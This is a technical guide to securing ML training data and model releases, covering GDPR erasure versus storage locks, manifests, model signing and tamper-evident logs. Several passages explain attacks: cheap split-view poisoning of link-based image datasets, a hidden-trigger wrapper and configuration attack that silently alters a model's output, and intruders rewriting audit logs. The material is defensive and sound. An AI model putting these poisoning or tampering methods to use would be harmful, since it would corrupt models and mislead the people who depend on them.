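Ten terabytes of web text will contain names, addresses, medical complaints and other personal details that people may want removed. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase data about them "without undue delay" in certain situations. These include when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, processed it unlawfully, or held it only with consent that the person has since withdrawn. The right has exceptions, among them legal obligations, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done, and up to two more months for complex or numerous requests.

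Article 32 of the GDPR also lists the ability to restore personal data after an incident among its security measures, which requires backups or something like them. A lab can therefore justify having a recovery copy, but not keeping one person's record in it indefinitely.

AWS warns that a customer can't fulfil a GDPR deletion request for an object in compliance mode. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that an organisation can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the law. The EDPB wrote this for blockchains, shared ledgers whose entries are very hard to remove, and it places chains that a single organisation controls partly outside the guidelines. The statement applies to a locked bucket only by analogy, but the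 reasoning carries over well because a lab that chose compliance mode created the impossibility itself.

The EDPB requires organisations to plan for erasure when they design a system, and warns that those who don't may have to delete the whole blockchain. It also rejects the idea that organisations may keep data for as long as the technology retains it. If an organisation doesn't need a blockchain's strong guarantees against change, the EDPB recommends using a different tool. The EDPB made erasure the subject of its 2025 coordinated enforcement action, partly, it says, because national authorities often receive complaints about it.

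Erasure can also help an intruder by destroying the only clean version of a file. Suppose somebody asks the lab on day 40 to remove a record from the altered shard. An engineer deletes the record from the current file, v2, and saves the result as v3. The lab then has to delete v1 and v2 because they also contain the record. This destroys v1, the only clean version, and leaves the tampering in v3. To prevent this, the engineer should check the current file against the signed list of hashes before editing it. If the lab wants to keep older versions, it can remove the record from a copy of each and then delete the originals.

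### The removal of LAION-5B

A member of the public's erasure request can usually wait a few weeks, but the LAION-5B dataset contained material that nobody may keep even that long. LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the LAION-5B dataset. Outside organisations confirmed many of them, and LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned edition with 2,236 links removed, about one in 2.6 million. LAION found these links by comparing its dataset with lists of links and image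 hashes from child-protection organisations, so its staff didn't have to look at the images.

Withdrawing the list did not remove the images from the disks of labs that had already downloaded them. LAION advised holders of the old dataset to compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one left out. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries. A lab that had put them under a one-year compliance lock could not have deleted them until the lock expired. It would have had to either keep committing that crime until then or close its AWS account, after which AWS would have kept the contents for another 90 days.

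Deleting the images doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, developers stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Governance mode is better for this kind of content, with the bypass permission and the hold permission given to different people. Compliance mode makes sense for files whose contents the lab knows completely, such as its tokenizer, configuration and lists of hashes.

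### Short locks, locked hashes and destroyed keys

Labs have three ways to soften the conflict between locks and deletion.

The simplest option is to shorten the lock. With an event hold and a duration of 30 days, the lab can release the hold when a deletion request arrives and delete the version 30 days later. An intruder who releases the hold must also wait 30 days, so each day the lab cuts from the wait for the person who made the request also leaves it one day less to discover an attack. As with expiry rules, 30 days is enough only if the lab compares hashes every week.

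Article 17 doesn't define undue delay in days. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a very similar law, accepts in its erasure guidance that data may remain in a backup for a time after an organisation removes it from live systems, provided the organisation doesn't use the data and tells the person clearly what will happen to it. On that basis a 30-day lock on a backup seems defensible but a ten-year lock doesn't, and even 30 days is too long for abuse images.

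The lab can also lock the hashes and leave the shards unlocked. This settles most of the legal problem but doesn't protect the copies needed for recovery. The lab would know on day 75 that the shard had changed but might have no clean copy to restore.

A hash can itself be personal data. If the lab hashes each record separately, anyone can guess a short record, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. The EDPB advises adding a secret key or a long random value to the input before hashing. It still treats the result as personal data, although nobody should be able to link it to the person once the organisation has deleted the original and the key or random value. The hash of a whole one-gigabyte shard is much safer, because a guesser would also need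 to reproduce all the other text in the shard.

The most ambitious way to erase locked data is to destroy its encryption key. The lab encrypts each record with a separate key, locks the encrypted shards, and stores the keys where it can delete them. When a person asks for erasure, the lab destroys the key to that person's record, which makes the record unreadable in every locked version. Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources* calls destroying a key for this purpose crypto-shredding. This method would also work for abuse images, without any waiting period, though a lab would want legal advice before relying on it.

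Google won't destroy a key that protects a locked object, so a lab can't use Google's keys for crypto-shredding until the lock expires, when it could simply delete the object. To make records unreadable sooner, the lab has to encrypt them itself before uploading them, with one key per document. At about five kilobytes per document, 10 terabytes holds two billion documents, and their keys would take up 64 gigabytes. That is manageable, but the table of keys must stay deletable, and an intruder who deletes it makes the entire dataset unreadable despite the locks. If the lab backs up the table, it has to erase keys from the backups too. Training jobs also need readable text, and destroying a key doesn't erase any decrypted copies they leave on a disk.

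The legal result is also uncertain. The EDPB accepts that deleting the key makes the data unintelligible, but only until somebody breaks the algorithm, and only if the key never leaked. It regards encrypted personal data as personal data and advises against putting it on a blockchain, partly because encryption will weaken over time while the chain is permanent. That is much less of a concern for a 90-day lock. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final guidelines for giving too little help on when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. The EDPB has since drafted separate guidelines on anonymisation, and another law firm, Gornitzky (2026), expects them to bring more certainty.

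For most labs, an event hold of about 30 days combined with weekly hash checks is probably the best compromise. It needs no new encryption system, and although it delays deletion, the delay is short and easy to explain to a regulator.

### What the EU AI Act requires labs to keep

The right to erasure has an exception for data that another law obliges a lab to keep. The EU AI Act of 2024 is the obvious law that might oblige a lab to keep its training data, but its three articles on record-keeping apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. A general language model like the one in the example isn't high-risk in itself, but a recruitment tool built on it would be.

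- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events while it operates, so that people can trace risks and monitor its use.
- Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, data protection law in particular, provides otherwise.

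These duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

None of the three articles requires anyone to keep the training data. The technical documentation must describe the data, including where it came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it, but needn't include a copy. The logs cover the finished system in operation, so they wouldn't show who replaced a shard on day 20. A lab can't rely on these articles to refuse a request to erase a person's record from its training set.

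Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but it lets them choose the measures and sets no period for keeping old versions. The documents that providers must keep for ten years are good candidates for compliance mode because they are small, the provider knows exactly what is in them, and the law fixes when retention ends.

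## Fixing and signing a whole dataset or model version

Versioning, soft delete and locks deal with one file at a time, but a training run reads thousands of files that have to fit together. For example, an engineer might move 1,000 documents from one shard to another on day 25 to even out their sizes. If the lab then finds that the first shard was altered and restores its day 19 version, the moved documents will be in both shards, and the next model will train on them twice. Mixing versions can do more damage in a model. The tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, so if the lab restores old weights but keeps a newer tokenizer, number 5,000 may stand for a different word from the one the model learned.

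To avoid such mixtures, the lab needs a fixed name for each complete state of its dataset or model, so that it can restore, check and train on that state as a unit.

### Manifests and content addressing

The signed list of hashes that the lab uses for its weekly check can provide such a name. A list like this, which records the path and hash of every file in a dataset or model, is called a manifest. A manifest for 10,000 shards takes up about a megabyte, and the lab can hash it too. That 64-character hash fixes all 10 terabytes, because changing, adding, removing or renaming any shard would change the manifest and therefore its hash. Some tools arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so that a reader can check one file without the whole list.

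Many tools also use content addressing, which means they store each file under its own hash instead of a chosen name. When an engineer corrects a shard, the corrected file gets a new address and the old file stays unchanged. Dataset versions that have a shard in common share one stored copy of it. If engineers rewrite 5% of the shards in a 10 TB dataset each month, twelve monthly snapshots take up 15.5 TB, compared with 120 TB for twelve full copies.

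With content addressing, engineers never rewrite a shard under its old name, so a lab on Google Cloud or Azure can use retention locks to block every such write without hindering their work. If an intruder still manages to put different text at the clean shard's address, anyone who rehashes the file will find that the hash doesn't match the file's name.

### Commits and table snapshots

Git, the version-control system in which most programmers keep their code, uses content addressing. Each saved state is a commit, a record that contains a hash covering all the files, the hash of the previous commit, the author's name and a message. The commit's name is its hash, so the name fixes both the files and the history that led to them. A branch such as "main" is only a label for one commit, and it moves to the new commit whenever somebody adds one to the branch.

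The Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, keeps each one in a Git repository. Git handles multi-gigabyte files poorly, so the Hub stores them separately. For each large file, it puts a short pointer file containing the file's SHA-256 hash and size in Git.

Labs have had fewer options for their own datasets. Chuvakin (2025), a security adviser at Google, writes in *Same same but also different* that version control is less mature for AI datasets than for code, although Google requires it for AI. Two open-source tools apply Git's approach to data in an object store. DVC (Data Version Control) keeps the data in a content-addressed store, such as an S3 bucket, and commits only a small file of hashes to Git. lakeFS is a server that sits in front of a bucket and lets users branch and commit the objects in it without copying the data for each branch.

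Organisations that keep their training data as tables often use Delta Lake or Apache Iceberg. Both store the rows in ordinary data files and add metadata that lists which files make up each version of the table. Delta Lake keeps a numbered log of files added and removed, while Iceberg writes a snapshot for each change. Users of either can query earlier versions of the table.

| Tool | What fixes a state | How to roll back | What destroys old states |
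|---|---|---|---|
| Git and the Hugging Face Hub | A commit hash | Revert the bad commit, or commit the old files again | A forced push followed by `git gc`; on the Hub, `super_squash_history` or permanent deletion of large files |
| DVC | A Git commit and the file hashes in it | `git checkout` of the old commit, then `dvc checkout` | `dvc gc`, with `--cloud` for the shared copy |
| lakeFS | A commit ID | `lakectl branch revert` | Its garbage-collection job |
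| Delta Lake | A version number in the table's log | `RESTORE` to an earlier version | `VACUUM` |
| Apache Iceberg | A snapshot ID | `rollback_to_snapshot` | `expire_snapshots` |

Engineers run most of the commands in the last column to save space, so one more run by an intruder may not stand out. A forced push moves a branch to a different history, and Git's clean-up later deletes the commits that no label or local log refers to. The Hub's `super_squash_history` irreversibly merges all of a branch's commits into one. Running `dvc gc --workspace --cloud` deletes every file in the shared store that the current checkout doesn't use, and after day 20 those files include the clean shard.

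The table formats also have short default windows. Delta Lake's `VACUUM` deletes files that the table stopped using more than seven days ago, so from day 27 onward it can remove the clean shard. Iceberg's `expire_snapshots` removes snapshots more than five days old by default, counting from when a snapshot was created, not when it was replaced. If the last write before the attack was on day 10, a clean-up on day 21 would destroy the clean state one day after the attack. Iceberg exempts tagged snapshots from expiry, so a lab should tag every snapshot it trains on. Delta Lake has no such tags, so the lab has to lengthen the window or copy the table.

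Versioning in the underlying object store can undo some of these losses. `VACUUM`, `expire_snapshots` and the clean-up jobs of DVC and lakeFS delete files by sending the store ordinary delete requests, which only add delete markers in a versioned S3 bucket. An administrator can restore the files unless the expiry rule for old versions has removed them.

The tools also differ in how well a version's name can be used to check its data. Delta Lake and Iceberg record each data file's path and size but no hash of its contents, even in the file lists that Iceberg calls manifests. An intruder who can write to the bucket directly can therefore replace a file with another of the same size without changing the table's history. These tables need a separate list of hashes.

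DVC records hashes, but it uses MD5, an old function for which anyone can now produce two files with the same hash. An intruder still can't make a file that matches the hash of a shard the lab wrote itself. However, an outside data supplier could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same MD5 hash, deliver the first and swap in the second later. DVC also doesn't recompute the hashes of files it downloads from most kinds of storage unless the lab turns on the `verify` setting. Checking the files against a SHA-256 manifest before training addresses both problems.

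### Pinning a job to a hash

A fixed state protects a model only if the training job loads that state. If the job's settings name the branch "main" or the "latest" version, the job loads whatever that label refers to when it starts, which on day 30 includes the altered shard. The settings can instead contain the hash of a manifest that the lab signed on day 15, which engineers call pinning. If the job then checks each shard against that manifest, it detects the mismatch and stops before training begins. The Hub's loading functions accept a full commit hash as the "revision" to load, but they default to "main".

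The code behind a version number can change. TanStack's *Postmortem* of a May 2026 attack on its JavaScript libraries listed references such as "@v6.0.2" and "@main" to other people's build tools as a standing risk. On GitHub, which hosts those tools, a tool's owner, or anyone who has taken over the owner's account, can attach the label "v6.0.2" to different code. TanStack has since replaced such references with commit hashes.

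A hash fixes whatever state the data is in when the hash is taken, so one taken on day 25 instead of day 15 would fix the altered shard instead of the clean one. Somebody therefore has to compare the new state with the last accepted one before changing the pin. Pinned jobs also don't receive corrections automatically, and when the lab erases a person's record, it has to retire every pin to a state that contains that record.

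### When the content behind a link changes

Some datasets consist only of links, so a hash of the list fixes the addresses but not the content behind them. An attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and change what they serve, which the 2025 joint guidance calls split-view poisoning. The attack goes back to a 2023 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which examined ten datasets of image links and found that control of at least 0.01% of the images in each cost no more than $60 a year. Older lists were easier targets because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day the COYO-700M dataset was released, a buyer with $1,000 could have taken over 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had lapsed in that time.

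To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of attempts. A related attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe in over 90% of attempts.

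Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none. They couldn't compare the LAION-400M images exactly because nobody had saved the original files, so they relied on numerical summaries of what each image showed, which can miss small changes.

Their defence is the hash check that the joint guidance also recommends, with the dataset's maintainer publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its link. It stops the attack but also discards a great deal of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a list from 2018, and downloaded the same links again in 2023:

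| Conceptual Captions 3M | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

A strict check would therefore have thrown away 1.8 million images that were still online. Most of these images had probably changed in harmless ways, such as a website resizing them or saving them in another format. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same under small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

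Maintainers added SHA-256 hashes to six of the datasets, four of them from LAION, after hearing from the researchers, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes. But three large datasets published after the first version of the paper came without them. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already included hashes when the researchers began, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

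People still rebuild datasets from links. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from Incidents1M, which its makers distribute as a list of web addresses. The downloader checks that each file has arrived complete and replaces dead links with others from the 1.7 million remaining. This keeps out broken files, but if a domain's new owner served a different image, it would pass as long as it was complete. Two people who run such a downloader a month apart will also probably get different datasets. A lab that downloads a list like this should keep the files it received and make a manifest of them. The lab can't prove that the files match what the list's makers saw, but later changes on the web won't affect its copy.

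### What a model signature covers

Manifests also make it possible to sign a model as a whole. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest of paths and hashes. It then signs the manifest. Hashing the example lab's 140 GB of weights takes a little over two minutes.

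The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, and according to OpenSSF the hashing and the signature format are the same in each case. Sigstore is a free public service that spares the signer from guarding a secret key for years. At the end of training, the job presents a token that proves its identity, such as a specific workflow in a company's code repository. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, which according to *Taming the Wild West of ML*, also from Sigstore, is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the company can look for models that an insider has signed in its name.

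Someone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature to confirm that a particular identity signed these files. They have to decide in advance which identity to expect, since anyone can produce a valid signature under their own account. If the example lab signs its model on day 61, the signature will be valid even though the model was trained on the altered shard.

A few large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's Kaggle has integrated the same signing format. Elsewhere the practice is new. Sigstore's signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), is still labelled "alpha", and Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes adoption in terms of maturity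 levels. Academic researchers reported in 2026 that people who run models on their own machines rarely use such integrity checks.

### Signing templates and configuration along with the weights

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested what happens when a signature covers a model's weights but not the small text files around them. A deployed model usually runs inside a wrapper, a script that puts the user's message into a template and formats the answer. The wrapper reads its settings from a configuration file. The attacker leaves the model untouched, hides a marker in the wrapper, and puts two hashes in the configuration file, one computed from the marker with a secret key and one from the text of the wrapper. Each time the wrapper runs, it recomputes both hashes and changes the model's answer if both match. Neither file looks suspicious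 when read alone.

The experiments made harmless changes to the output, such as adding a banner or disclaimer. On the five main models, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. Tests of the model's ability would have been unlikely to reveal the attack, because accuracy on six standard tasks changed by less than two percentage points. When the signature covered the weights or packages but not the wrapper and configuration, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases. The size of this drop means little, because there is no obvious reason for signing the weights to lower the rate when the attack doesn't touch them, and Arif and colleagues attribute such differences to how outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered. Signing everything, including the wrapper and configuration, blocks the attack by construction, because the edited files no longer match the manifest.

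The attack is harder to carry out than these rates suggest. The secret key has to be on the machine that runs the wrapper, so the attacker needs some influence over the deployment as well as the files. Without a key, an attacker can still write the change openly into the wrapper. A careful reader could find it there, but checking a signature on the weights would not reveal it. A lab's manifest should therefore list the tokenizer, templates, configuration and wrapper code as well as the weights. The deployment system should check the files again when it loads them, because somebody may have edited them on the serving machine since the download.

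### Valid signatures from a hijacked pipeline

The attack on TanStack shows how an intruder can get a genuine signature without stealing a long-lived key. TanStack publishes its libraries through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to TanStack, the attacker proposed a change to one of its code repositories on 11 May 2026. An automated job that measures package sizes ran the proposed code without waiting for approval, which planted malware in a cache of downloaded files shared with the project's other jobs. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

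That evening a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate change, which started the release job. The job loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware read the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages directly to npm between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The malware stole passwords and access keys from machines that installed these versions and tried to spread to other packages that its victims maintained. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that the uploads went through TanStack's legitimate publishing identity and that the attacker hadn't modified the release workflow.

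The packages also carried valid provenance, a signed statement of which source code and build system had produced them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for such statements. Its *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), named after the worm, says the signatures were genuine and named the right repository and workflow, but that npm's provenance reaches only Build Level 2, not Level 3 as several reports had said. Level 2 requires a hosted build system and authenticated statements. Level 3 also requires that builds can't plant files in each other's caches or reach the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but TanStack's account supports the distinction, since the attack depended on a shared cache and a readable token.

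Stricter checks by users wouldn't have helped much. SLSA acknowledges that a rule accepting only the expected builder, repository and workflow would have let the packages through. The one visible anomaly was that packages had appeared even though both release jobs had failed. TanStack had no alert for this and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. It admits it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages was also slow, because npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that others depend on. That rule protects users from losing software they need, but here it kept the malicious versions available until npm's staff could remove them.

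The worm also reached packages from the AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved an affected developer's device but not the company's infrastructure. As soon as a program on Linux loaded version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package, the package ran a script that stole credentials. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the source repository contained no matching commit or release job, and the upload had bypassed the normal release pipeline. A user who required provenance from that pipeline would have rejected version 2.4.6, but the TanStack packages would have passed the same test.

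Pinning protects against both, as long as the pin predates the attack. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on the software company's build machines to 19:21, within about a minute of the first upload. The speed suggests that a job had fetched the newest version automatically. A job pinned to the hash of an earlier version would have kept using that version. Grafana Labs replaced all but one of the stolen credentials, and an attacker used the remaining one to copy its code repositories and demand a ransom. The attacker also made changes through automated accounts. Because the code was in Git, staff could identify and revert those changes within a day of confirming the breach, though reviewing the rest took until 26 May.

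The example lab's stolen credentials could include the key that lets somebody replace a shard. There is also a danger in how the finished weights are signed. If the training job signs its own output, malware inside the job can sign any file. The lab should give the signing identity to a separate job that runs no training code and shares no cache with the training job. Malware in the training job then can't sign files at will, but the separate job will still sign bad weights if the training job passes them to it.

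SLSA also recommends that an independent party rebuild the same source on its own machines and compare the results. That isn't practical for a 70-billion-parameter model, because a second run would take another month and parallel computation seldom produces identical weights twice. It can work for steps before training, such as cleaning and splitting the raw text, which give the same output every time if the scripts avoid randomness. A second, isolated machine can repeat those steps and compare its manifest with the first before anyone signs either.

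## Tamper-evident logs

Signed manifests can show that a shard changed between day 15 and day 29, but investigators need an audit log to find out which account changed it. The log is also a file, so an intruder with administrator rights on the machine that stores it can delete the entry about the shard or put an innocent engineer's name in it.

In a tamper-evident log, changing or deleting a line leaves a mismatch that anyone who checks the log can find. The log can't prevent the edit or restore the original line, so the lab still needs a locked copy of the log somewhere else.

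### Hash chains

Most designs start from a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value as h₀. The newest hash, called the head, therefore depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the log has four entries, and an intruder changes the account name in the second one from "training job" to "data engineer". The two-character codes in the table stand in for real 64-character hashes.

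| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Day 15: release engineer signs the manifest | 3f | 3f |
| 2. Day 20: training job overwrites the shard | a8 | 0d |
| 3. Day 25: data engineer corrects another shard | 51 | 9b |
| 4. Day 30: training begins | c6 | e2 |

Anyone who recomputes the hashes from the top finds the first mismatch at entry 2, the edited entry. If the intruder replaces that entry's stored hash, a8, with the recomputed hash, 0d, the first mismatch moves to entry 3, because its stored hash, 51, was computed from a8.

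The intruder can continue to the end of the chain, though, and replace all the old hashes with 0d, 9b and e2. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody can tell by looking at it that it was changed. Rewriting a chain should take about as long as checking it. In *AuditWeave*, a paper about a logging library for AI work, Nakrani (2026) checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds on one processor core.

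Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two form a valid chain with a8 as its head. On day 20, when entry 2 is the newest, he can remove it without recomputing anything, and the next legitimate entry will follow from 3f.

Both tricks fail if someone outside the intruder's reach has a copy of the head. Suppose the logging machine sends its head and the number of entries to a separate account every hour. Investigators who recompute the rewritten chain get e2 where the separate account has c6, and a shortened chain has fewer entries than the account recorded. The intruder can still change or remove entries added since the last copy without being detected. If the machine sends its head at 14:00 and he replaces the shard at 14:05, he has 55 minutes to remove the entry. Sending the 32-byte head every minute would give him at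 most a minute and use only 46 kilobytes a day.

### Keys that change after every entry

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a logging design for devices that can't report constantly, such as electronic wallets that contact a bank's computer only now and then. The design protects the entries a machine made before an intruder took it over. It also appeared in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

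The logging machine starts with a secret key A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it then takes three steps:

1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute an authentication code for the new head. Nobody can produce this code without the key.
3. It computes the next key as a hash of the current one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. He can't run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys, and without them he can't produce a valid code for an earlier entry he has rewritten. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted machine can check every code because it has the initial key, A₀, and can hash it forward to any position.

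The intruder can still delete entries. If he cuts the log back to entry 90, he can't add a new entry 91, because the key for it has been erased. But he could present the shortened log as complete. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the machine write a closing entry when a log ends and then erase the last key, so that nobody can close the log at an earlier point. An open log has no closing entry yet, so the trusted machine can't distinguish a shortened log from a copy made earlier in the day. It needs some other sign of how long the log should be, such as an entry every minute.

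Tamper-evident logs don't protect entries written after an intruder takes control of the logging machine, because from then on the intruder decides what it writes. Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password at 13:40, takes control of the logging machine at 14:00 and replaces the shard at 14:05. The log will reliably show the login, which gives investigators an account name and a time to start from, but it may omit the replacement or blame it on somebody else. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who takes control just before the machine changes its key can also falsify the latest entry.

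They also concede that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the trusted one doesn't need the scheme, because it can send each entry there immediately. A lab's data centre normally has such a connection, so the changing keys are mainly a fallback for when a fault or an intruder has cut it.

The trusted machine must also be honest and secure, since anyone who knows A₀ can forge the whole log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey mentions a later version by Jason Holt that uses digital signatures. Signatures let an auditor check a log without being able to forge it.

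Schneier and Kelsey also propose that machines record one another's log heads. If the storage server and the login server exchange heads every few minutes and write them into their own logs, an intruder who rewrites one log has to rewrite the other. Schneier and Kelsey offer no cryptographic remedy for deletion and recommend media that nobody can erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. A retention lock now serves the same purpose.

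### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow because the log's operator has to supply a hash for every later entry to prove that the entry belongs to a chain with a given head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that in a log of 80 million entries, this takes 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB. The paper's prototype, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed about 3 KB for the same proof.

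This kind of tree is a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
               /            \
          t1234              t5678
          /   \              /   \
       t12     t34        t56     t78
       / \     / \        / \     / \
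      t1  t2  t3  t4     t5  t6  t7  t8
```

In the diagram, t3 is the hash of entry 3, t34 is the hash of t3 and t4 joined together, and so on up to the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so it serves the same purpose as the head of a chain.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the proof consists of the three hashes t4, t12 and t5678, so the other seven entries can stay private. The reader hashes entry 3 to get t3, then combines t3 with t4 to get t34. Combining t12 with t34 gives t1234, and combining that with t5678 gives the root. If the result matches a root the reader already trusts, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the reader has it.

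Each doubling of the tree adds one hash to the proof. The same method works for the files in a dataset, with one shard in place of each entry. A tree with 13 levels of pairing holds only 8,192 shards, so 10,000 shards require 14 levels, which can hold 16,384. An inclusion proof therefore needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each. The lab could do without these proofs, because its entire manifest is only about a megabyte. For a collection the size of LAION-5B, a full list of hashes would take up 187 gigabytes, while a proof for one image would be about one kilobyte.

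A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier, shorter one unchanged. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of t1234 and t56. The log now has eight entries, and the proof consists of t1234, t56 and t78. The auditor makes two calculations:

- Combining t1234 with t56 should give the saved root.
- Combining t56 with t78 gives t5678, and combining t1234 with that should give the new root.

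If an intruder has changed entry 2 in the meantime, the t1234 in his tree is different. The original t1234 fails the second calculation, his own fails the first, and he can't find a value that passes both.

The best-known tamper-evident logs record the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines inclusion and consistency proofs for these logs. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels in the hash tree, or 15 hashes for a log of 10,000 entries. Before hashing, the log puts a byte of value 0 in front of each entry and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off two joined hashes as an entry. The logs can't stop a certificate authority from issuing a certificate to the wrong person, but website owners can watch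 the logs for certificates they didn't request.

A lab can also use a tree to prove that a search result is complete. Crosby and Wallach flag certain entries and copy each flag to every node above the entry, where the hashes cover it too. If the lab flags every entry that records an overwrite or a deletion, investigators can request all flagged entries and get a proof that none are missing. The proof includes a single hash for each branch that has no flags. The same method lets a lab delete old entries by an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which is useful if the log contains personal data. However, the lab has to choose the flags when it starts the log and can't add new ones later.

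Signing takes most of the processing time. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core when it signed each new root itself, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Even the lower rate is ample for recording every write to 10,000 shards, but a busy bucket in which each training process logs every read could exceed it.

### Different histories for different readers

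Proofs protect readers only if all readers have the same root. An intruder who controls the log server and its signing key can maintain two trees, one that includes the entry about the shard and one that doesn't. The server uses the complete tree when the training team looks up its own entries, and the other when an auditor asks for recent changes. Each tree has signed roots and valid inclusion proofs, and each grows consistently, so neither the team nor the auditor notices anything wrong.

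Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can do this. They conclude that users must treat the log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy out of their standard.

Readers can detect a forked history by comparing roots. If two roots for the same number of entries differ, or if the log can't produce a consistency proof between a shorter and a longer version, somebody has forked the history. Because the log signed both roots, anyone holding the pair can prove the misconduct to others. Crosby and Wallach's design requires everyone who adds an entry to send the resulting root to auditors at once, and it requires at least one auditor to be honest. The operator can also publish each root so that everybody sees the same one.

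Auditors can check a random sample of roots instead of all of them. If they check one in ten, an intruder who presents a single false root has a 90% chance of going undetected, but one who presents 50 has a chance of about 0.5%. In the lab's case, the intruder may need only one false root, on day 20, and each check uses only about half a kilobyte of data, so there is little reason to skip any.

In some newer logs, independent witnesses make the comparison routinely. A witness keeps the latest root it has seen, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures.

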